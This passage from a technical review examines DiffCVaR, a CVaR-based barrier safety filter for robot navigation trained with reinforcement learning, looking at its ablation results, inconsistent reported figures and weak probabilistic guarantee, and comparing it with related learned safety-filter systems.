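| Learned risk levels | 85.4% | 97.0% |

The learned margin contributes more than the learned risk levels. It adds 7.2 points when the risk levels are fixed and 11.6 when they are learned. Learning the risk levels adds 5.0 points when the margin is also learned, but only 0.6 when it is fixed, which could easily be chance. Doing so may therefore help only with a learned margin, although Wang and colleagues conclude that each component contributes independently.

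With both settings fixed, the CVaR filter reached 84.8 per cent, close to BarrierNet's 83.2. The gain over an added filter therefore seems to come mostly from training through the filter, and the gain over BarrierNet mostly from the learned margin. Wang and colleagues did not test an ordinary differentiable filter with a learned margin, so it is hard to say how much CVaR itself contributes.

The paper reports two average travel times for DiffCVaR, 6.86 seconds in the main comparison and 14.42 seconds in the ablation study, although the success, collision and timeout rates are the same in both. The longer time fits better with the tests on larger obstacles, where successful runs took 14.5 seconds. If it is correct, the robot takes more than twice as long with DiffCVaR as with the unfiltered policy, which took 6.4 seconds, and the claim that DiffCVaR is efficient is much weaker.

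Reinforcement learning without a filter also has two reported success rates, 58.2 per cent in the main comparison and 80.4 per cent in the ablation study. The difference may be because the policy in the ablation study uses DiffCVaR's way of representing the obstacles. If so, this representation raised success by 22 percentage points, more than the filter and both learned settings together added afterwards.

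### The guarantee beside the results

According to the abstract, the method provides "explicit probabilistic safety constraints", and a theorem converts the risk levels into a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for the whole run. With the settings used in the tests, however, that bound is practically zero.

The shorter travel time of 6.86 seconds corresponds to 69 steps. With a total risk of 0.5 per step, the simple formula guarantees a safe run with probability 0.5⁶⁹, or about 2 in a thousand billion billion. The tighter Gaussian version does better. If the three obstacles share the risk equally, each has a level of 1/6, which limits the chance of violating its condition to 6.7 per cent. The three chances add up to 20 per cent, and

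(1 − 0.20)⁶⁹ ≈ 0.0000002

or about 2 in 10 million. If the runs really took 14.4 seconds, the tighter bound falls to about 1 in 100 trillion.

To guarantee that 97 per cent of 69-step runs are safe, the simple formula would require a total risk of about 0.00044 per step, roughly a thousandth of the value used. The filter would then allow a much smaller range of controls, and at more steps it would allow none. The high success rate is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not explain.

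Even this small guarantee does not strictly apply to the tested system, because the theorem covers all the obstacles and the filter constrains only the three nearest. The fourth-nearest may be more dangerous if it is heading straight for the robot, since the two can approach each other at up to 3 metres per second. The policy sees every obstacle and may learn to avoid this one, but that is not guaranteed.

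The theorem also does not cover steps where the filter used slack, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often it did so. Finally, the probability limit has to hold between commands as well as when the filter chooses a control. They show that this is reasonable if the interval between commands is short enough, but do not check it for the 0.1-second interval in the tests.

The noise model may matter most in practice. The simulator gave the filter the exact weights and spreads of the obstacles' possible movements, to separate the filter's performance from prediction errors. On a real robot, another program would have to estimate them. The tests with more and larger obstacles used the same noise model, so they do not show what happens when it is wrong. Suganda and Hu's uncalibrated CVaR filter failed in most runs when the prediction errors changed, which suggests that a wrong model could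 have a large effect.

### Other systems that combine learning with a risk-based barrier

Few other systems from 2025 and 2026 combine these ideas, and the closest ones use a different risk measure or do not train the policy through the filter. *SafeMind* (2026), a controller for four-legged robots, adjusts its caution online and has a differentiable filter, but its risk correction uses the variance of the noise instead of CVaR.

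Lederer and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find the barrier function. They assign a penalty to unsafe states and learn its expected discounted total under a given policy. The safe set consists of the states where this total stays below a threshold. This removes the need to design a score by hand, but the entropic guarantee depends on how accurately the algorithm has learned the total.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR in a learned barrier condition. A robot hand must turn and move objects without dropping them. This task is too complicated for a hand-designed safety score, so a network predicts a distribution for how safe the hand will remain after each action. The filter requires the CVaR of this prediction to be at least α times the CVaR for a fallback action, the one the network predicts to be safest.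 It runs on an already trained policy and searches between the proposed action and the fallback for one that meets this condition. The filter offers no guarantee because the safety prediction is learned.

The researchers compared the CVaR filter with a simpler one that learns small corrections to the policy's actions and uses neither CVaR nor a barrier condition. In simulations with a rubber duck, the policy alone reached 92.1 per cent of its goals and dropped the duck in 9.1 per cent of attempts. The simpler filter cut the drop rate to 4.5 per cent and reached 91.3 per cent of goals. With a retention rate of 0.95 and a risk level of 0.3, the CVaR filter had a similar drop rate, 4.8 per cent, but reached only 82.0 per cent of goals.
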